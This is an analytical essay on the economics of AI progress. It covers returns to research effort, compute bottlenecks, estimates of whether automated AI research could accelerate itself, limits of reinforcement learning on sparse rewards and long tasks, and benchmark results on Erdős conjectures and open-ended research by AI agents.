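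Suppose both exponents are 1, and 100 researchers raise A from 1 to 2 in a year. The same team adds the same amount in each later year, so A goes to 3 and then 4, and growth falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. Doubling A again in the second year would take 200 researchers, and again in the third year 400. Other exponents change the price of each doubling:

| λ | β | λ/β | Effort needed to double A again in the same time |
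|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Twice as much |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Four times as much |

The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, r. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ or β. If β is above zero, steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing effort. With constant effort, progress slows but does not stall. The same is true in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of the time horizon, which is a version of this model with experimental compute as the only kind of effort.

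### Evidence from other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. It treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. In case after case, the number of researchers had risen substantially while their productivity had fallen sharply. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

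The eighteenfold rise in research effort, often cited as a sign of exhaustion, is small compared with the gain in transistor density. Over about 45 years, density doubled some 22 times, while research effort doubled slightly more than four times. That is a return of about five doublings in density for each doubling of effort, and chipmakers needed less than 7% more researchers each year. The return is much lower for the US economy as a whole. EdCentral, an education site, quotes Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. If that rate is 2% a year, income rises by about 29% with each doubling of effort, a return of roughly 0.4. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but effort had to grow faster than results only in the economy as a whole.

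Some economists also dispute the way Bloom and colleagues frame the question. An OECD essay illustrates the disagreement with crop yields, where constant research effort led to constant absolute gains but slower percentage growth. A gain of 0.03 tonnes a year is 1.5% when a field yields 2 tonnes, but 1% when it yields 3. Research is as productive as ever if progress is measured in tonnes. Percentages seem a better measure of algorithmic efficiency, since halving the compute for a task halves its cost whatever the starting point. Capability has no agreed unit, so whether returns appear to diminish can depend on the choice of scale.

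### Evidence from machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu applied the method to machine learning in 2020. According to the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, he measured effort by the number of people publishing on a topic, and progress by scores on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. Effort rose greatly, but progress did not visibly speed up. In the Jones model, this means that productivity per researcher fell.

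Both measures have weaknesses. Many of the people who joined the field may have been applying existing methods rather than trying to improve them. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so a system that goes from 98% to 99% gains only one point even though it halves its errors. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* uses indirect signs instead. It reports that between 1983 and 2023, AI papers had increasingly large teams and cited more earlier work, as one would expect if each new idea took more people and more prior knowledge. But teams may also have grown because experiments need more engineering, and a larger literature gives everyone more to cite.

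Progress in efficiency has been fairly steady over the same years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the compute needed to match AlexNet has fallen about threefold a year since 2012. They credit many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, whereas the MIT group attributes most of the gain in language models to the Transformer. Either way, if effort grew while the rate of progress stayed the same, improvements were getting harder to find, and the field compensated by adding people and computers.

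### What researchers thought they would have lost

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most. They gave the lowest estimates for researcher effort and progress in algorithms, with funding and work on datasets in between. The differences were modest, and Grace and colleagues take the results as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

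The answers are hard to interpret. For every input, unexpectedly many people said that either none or all of the progress would have been lost. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of them had misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for researchers and computers, and progress in algorithms comes largely from the other four inputs.

Halving research effort could also mean two different things in the Jones model. Suppose r is 1 and efficiency triples each year. If there had been half as many researchers throughout the decade, but their number had grown at the same rate, efficiency would have ended up at about half its actual level, leaving the field only seven or eight months behind. If the growth rate of effort had been halved instead, the long-run rate of algorithmic progress would have halved too. Two respondents with the same view of research could therefore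 have answered "almost nothing" and "half" because they interpreted the question differently.

### If AI does the research

So far, people have done nearly all the research, and the number of researchers cannot double every few months for long. AI systems might be able to do the research instead. A laboratory that halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher can run twice as many on the same chips. If such systems did all the research, R would grow in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β).

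Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency adds more effort than the next doubling requires. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the number of automated researchers keeps rising. The table gives the length of successive doublings in months, assuming the first takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
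| 1.40 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Moore's law had a return well above 1 without running away, because faster chips did little of the work of designing the next ones.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% credible interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1.

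The first row of the table uses the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for λ and β. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with these values and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

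A λ of 1.40 is suspicious, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times faster. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust only the ratio of the exponents. But how quickly research accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents. With the same ratio and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years.

Counting papers on language models also leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. If effort in those fields grew more slowly, the true return is higher than the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because compute grew throughout the period. Some of the gains credited to research may have appeared only because training runs got larger, as the MIT group's results suggest. In that case, r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

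Ho and Whitfill are also wary of the model itself. Economists developed it for economies in which research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automated research might raise the inputs by several orders of magnitude. With an unlimited number of researchers, the formula gives unlimited progress at once, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also counts researchers without regard to ability, though endless copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates AI efficiency, which increases the research done per unit of compute, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Its model leaves out compute shortages, the main reason to doubt the acceleration.

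### Can labour replace experimental compute?

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate that counts compute as well as staff. They based it on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, they inferred that compute makes up about two thirds of the cost of research. Weighting the two growth rates by cost share, they estimated that research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, so r comes to slightly less than 1.

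That return assumes that labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, its effect can be estimated with Cobb-Douglas, a common formula that gives each input a fixed weight. With a weight of one third for labour, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only 26%, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r shrink by a factor of three. The largest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a similar formula for technology in general but gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of American research spending. Automated researchers might therefore speed up progress in a typical field more easily than in AI.

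Cobb-Douglas assumes that the weights stay the same however abundant labour becomes, which may overstate or understate how easily labour can replace chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough clever researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many researchers there are. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. If σ were 0.5 and both inputs had equal weight, the limit would be a factor of two.

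*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and a regression on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a laboratory to use about 28% more compute per employee.

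But laboratories may have bought more compute because their experiments had to get bigger. To find out whether an idea will work in the largest models, researchers may need to test it at close to that scale. If a laboratory has 100 units of research compute and a frontier training run takes 10, it can run ten full-sized experiments. If both numbers grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. When Whitfill and Wu measured the input as the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

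If σ is above 1, automated research could accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as they accumulated. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would also be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data cannot show which of these possibilities is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of each company's training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The one-third ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to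 final training runs, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of training. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

One result counts against easy substitution. Adjusting for the size of frontier training runs reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to about zero, but should have left it unchanged if raw compute were the right measure. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also describes University of Chicago research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements with the greatest benefit at scale take the most compute to find and validate. However, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, as the scaling-law studies did, and might learn to do it better. The question matters for a stall as well as for an explosion,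 because AI researchers cannot compensate for a shortage of chips if large experiments are indispensable.

### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories say that AI already does much of their work, but outsiders cannot check most of their figures. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also says that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

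These numbers measure how much the laboratories use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. Code is only one part of research, and AI can produce more of it without producing better ideas. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Staff surveys about productivity are more relevant. In the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's researchers estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains. People may misjudge their own productivity, and the estimates are a poor guide to research that depends on waiting for experiments.

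Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI is getting better at deciding what to do next, as well as at carrying out instructions. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

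### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into a test of whether AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. For that to happen, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1: the return to research effort, how strongly effort responds to more capable AI, and how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

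The calculation measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a return to research effort of 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. It uses 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. If every point made research 15% more productive, that gain would add about 1% to research effort. At a return of 1, this is just enough to offset the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each point to raise research productivity by more than 15%.

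They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff say, each point added about 9% to their productivity, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. The calculation combines one model's score with a survey about another model, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would give 4.4% per point.

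Even if people really became four times as productive, total research effort would grow by less than that, because much of it is experimental compute. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, total effort would rise only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The 9% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the average since early 2025 than to a central estimate. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably grown over that time.

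The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to effort were 1.2 to 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from paper counts, the threshold would fall to between 13% and 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it only near the bottom of that range. If laboratories' use of AI has made total effort grow much faster than threefold a year, as OpenAI's 100-fold figure might suggest, and efficiency has not kept pace, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, also regard the earlier findings on substitution as inconclusive. They want laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI assistance.

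AI could also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only the second. However efficient the second stage becomes, training still needs at least 50 units, so the total gain cannot exceed a factor of two. Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. Code that already uses half a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with making code faster, and less with new architectures, whose value may become clear only in a large, expensive experiment.

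Feedback below the threshold would still make a slowdown less severe. Suppose staff and chips stopped growing, and λ and β were both 1. Without help from AI, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take twice as long as the one before. If each ECI point made research 3% more productive, each doubling would take about three quarters longer than the one before, and at 9% per point, about a third longer.

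## Experiments on harder tasks: rare rewards, long tasks and large searches

AI can take over more of AI research only if training works on long tasks with uncertain results. Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) for such tasks. They reward a language model already trained on text for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The resulting reasoning models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Their scores have risen a great deal, but a reward gives a model far less information to learn from than text does.

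### What a reward tells a model

A model that learns from text gets a correction at every token. In RL, the model has to produce a complete attempt itself and often gets only a pass or a fail at the end. A common family of methods, called policy gradients, estimates the slope of the expected reward J as

∇J(θ) = average of (r − b) ∇ log π(y)

Here y is an attempt, π(y) is the probability that a model with parameters θ produces it, r is its reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. The update makes every token of a better-than-average attempt more likely and every token of a worse one less likely. It does not identify which of ten thousand tokens contained the mistake, so training needs many attempts to isolate it. If every attempt fails, r equals b each time and the estimated slope is zero. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts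 and makes eight attempts at each problem will fail all eight on more than 99% of problems and learn nothing from them.

The average information in a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Attempts give the most information on average, one bit each, when the model succeeds half the time. When it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a success gives about 10 bits because it is so rare, but a failure gives only 0.0014 bits. Nearly every attempt fails, so the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model completes 999 times in 1,000 gives equally little information.

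The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the information a model can get from rewards and from text in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token of text provides at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits for most of training. Early reasoning models used 10,000 tokens or more on a hard problem. He guesses that models use a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The table combines his figures with the formula.

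| Training signal | Tokens produced | Maximum information | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 | About 3 bits | 3 |
| Reward, 50% success | 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| Reward, success once in 1,000 attempts | 10,000 | 0.011 bits | 0.000001 |
| Reward, 50% success | 1 million | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

Longer attempts therefore reduce the information the model gets per token, much as rarer successes do, and a task with both reduces it further. With a million tokens per attempt and one success in 1,000 attempts, the model would get about a hundred-millionth of a bit per token.

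These are upper limits, and Ord gives several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from them. A model may learn less than the limit from either signal. Developers can sometimes reward partial success, which conveys more than one bit. And a bit about whether the model succeeded at a useful task may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that inefficiency will mainly reduce breadth. For example, DeepMind's Go program reached superhuman strength through RL but could not have played even noughts and crosses. If he is right, reasoning models will keep improving at the tasks laboratories train them on, but gains on other tasks will become less common.

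### Does RL teach anything new?

RL may have raised scores so much, despite conveying so little information, because it mostly selects among abilities that a model already acquired from text. Picking one strategy out of a thousand takes only about ten bits. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

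An invented example shows why k matters. Before RL, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Afterwards, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model cannot exceed 50%, because it never solves B.

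Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts at each, but the base models (the versions before RL) overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the group read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems on one test, the base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once.

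The base models also assigned high probability to solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, which suggests that the base models could already produce them before RL. A model distilled from a stronger one did better than its base model at every k, so distillation added abilities, unlike RL in these tests.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, argues that if RL mostly brings out existing abilities, pretraining limits what RL can achieve. More RL compute would help only until the model could reliably do whatever it had previously done occasionally. The post points out that the base model needed about as many attempts to overtake the trained one when Yue and colleagues changed the algorithm, and slightly fewer when they trained for longer. It also acknowledges that with far more compute, RL might begin to create new abilities, as it did in board games.

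Yue and colleagues likewise left open whether much larger training runs would change the result. Others have since disputed the result. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. This can keep the success rate well above zero, so that each attempt provides more information to learn from.

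*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is better known for arguing that reasoning models fail, but it also adds to the evidence against a general limit. It compared commercial reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length, giving both the same number of tokens. On an older mathematics test, the two did about equally well given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On moderately difficult puzzles, the reasoning models kept a clear lead.

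Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right 10% of the time, it would complete the whole task once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the task about once in eight attempts, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. Yue and colleagues used single problems, which can't show a gain of this kind. Reliability also matters because a user rarely has a way to pick the one correct answer out of 256.

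### The price of more RL

Ord's second argument is that RL takes much more compute than inference to produce the same improvement. Developers can use compute for RL during training, or for inference, by letting the finished model write more tokens before it answers. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using charts that OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase.

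These numbers fit the rule that each tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds of success. Using 10,000 times the compute raised the score from 20% to 80%, which takes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold rise, or four doublings. Moving from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, as the rule predicts for a hundredfold increase. A later chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, slightly more than the rule predicts. By the same rule, getting from 80% to 99% would take roughly another 40,000-fold increase in compute.

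With a rule of this kind, plotting the score against the logarithm of compute gives an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off near the top. In 2025 Khatri and colleagues fitted such curves to RL training. A curve may level off well below 100%, and then adding compute would never produce the highest scores. But a plateau describes one training method on one set of tasks, and a better method or a harder set could start a new curve.

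RL seemed to need little compute when laboratories were doing little of it. The table shows how the total changes with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

| RL compute, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord estimates that each row brings roughly the same improvement as letting the model write three times as many tokens. The early rows were good value for companies with many users. He thinks xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4 by July 2025, and that the other leading laboratories were not far behind. He roughly estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. In November 2025 he expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before RL became too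 expensive to scale.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data on RL scaling are thin. Ord's slopes come mainly from one company's charts of one competition, and the original version had no numbers on the compute axis. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, so a model that is too expensive to run today may soon be affordable. This argument addresses the worry about running costs better than the worry about training. If Ord's slope is correct, cheaper inference would not raise the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute, although better algorithms might. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because laboratories keep their training curves confidential.

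### Small errors in long tasks

A long task is difficult even for a system that knows how to do every part of it. With 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 99.9% reliability it is about 90%. The number of steps that a system can complete half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

where p is the success rate per step. This gives 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the manageable task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that small gains per step do give language models large gains in task length.

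The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. Real tasks differ on all three counts. If a system is 99% reliable at each step and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.9%. But an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. The formula also implies that a system's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's figures for 2025 put it below a fifth, so some tasks must be hard for reasons other than their length.

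Puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple seemed to show a more abrupt failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and restacking blocks. The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens and collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

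On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy reached zero, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and that there was a limit to what longer reasoning could achieve.

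A constant error rate would produce a similar collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right goes from mostly succeeding to almost always failing when the puzzle grows by three or four disks. Cutting its error rate tenfold lets it handle only about three more disks, which is disappointing even though the improvement looks large when measured in moves. A constant error rate could also explain why giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help, since they could still make mistakes in carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

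*The Illusion of Thinking* drew two main criticisms. The first, made in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, whereas other puzzles need fewer moves and much more planning. The second is that the longest solutions exceed the token limit. Writing out all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens even at two tokens a move. When asked instead for a short program that would print the solution, several models gave a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. However, the token limit cannot explain failures at eight or ten disks. The test with programs was only preliminary, and the models may have remembered the program because it is a standard textbook exercise.

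The second criticism is that some of the puzzles had no solution, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), so a model could not have passed however well it reasoned. This undermines the results for those puzzles but not for the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

The puzzles show that the models of early 2025 could not carry out very long procedures without tools. This doesn't mean they had no way to solve the puzzles, since a model that can write and run a program doesn't have to perform thousands of steps perfectly itself. In practice, a system with tools need not be limited by what its network can do unaided.

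### Searches through programs and proofs

Tools help less when nobody knows a procedure for finding the answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tackles such problems by combining a language model with an evolutionary search. The model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the model then builds on the better versions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among several systems that have improved programs or algorithms where a computer could evaluate every candidate. AlphaEvolve's reported successes are in mathematics and computing.

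An evolutionary search works best when small improvements raise the score. If one program runs 1% faster than another, the search can build on the faster one and approach a good solution in small steps. Most unsolved problems in mathematics have no such gradual score, because they require a proof of a general statement, and a proof with an irreparable gap doesn't prove the statement.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measured how well AI systems do on such problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

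Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models that had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. It disproved one with a counterexample for $218 and proved the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including these attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

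| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

None of the 172 attempts at other problems succeeded. If all of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. Astra seems to have had a good chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest, so giving it ten attempts instead of one would not have produced ten times as many solutions. Repeating a search doesn't help much if the model never produces the right kind of argument.

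The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane, its written proof filled 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that Lean's library did not yet contain. In the Erdős tests, a model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the translation.

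Other people had solved many more of the conjectures within weeks. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. A quarter of these very difficult problems had therefore been solved in about two months, which would be hard to reconcile with a stall in AI mathematics.

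The figure of 2 comes from one attempt per problem at a fixed price, while the 17 includes everything anyone tried at any price, so the rise from 2 to 17 does not measure how fast the models improved. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao complaining that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database in which only 1 to 2% of AI attempts at Erdős problems had succeeded, mostly on the easier ones. Astra's 3% on a much harder selection suggests real progress since then, though the two rates come from different procedures.

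Mathematicians have taken the results seriously. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Research with no answer key

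Kirgis and colleagues studied how AI agents perform when no program can score the result. They obtained the central questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives unfamiliar inputs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model use, plus graphics processors for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

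They rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with little help beyond a repair to the software that controlled them. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed before the experiment had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

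The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

Poor feedback does not fully explain this. Each agent could ask other AI systems for reviews, and in about fifteen rounds its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. A trial on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software produced similar failures.

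Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could serve as rewards in RL if models can recognise bad research more reliably than they can produce good research. But both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers could tell good work from bad or would have rejected any paper.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases are unlikely to explain such low scores, but the results may not apply to research that needs less originality. Much of AI development consists of improving a known measure, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model.

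### Does checkability explain the difference?

Automatic checks help AI progress, as the contrast between proofs and research papers suggests. They let a laboratory run millions of training attempts without paying anyone to mark them, and they let a finished system discard its own mistakes. But a check does not make an answer easy to find. Astra failed to solve 66 of the 68 Erdős conjectures within the budget, even though Lean could have verified a solution to any of them.

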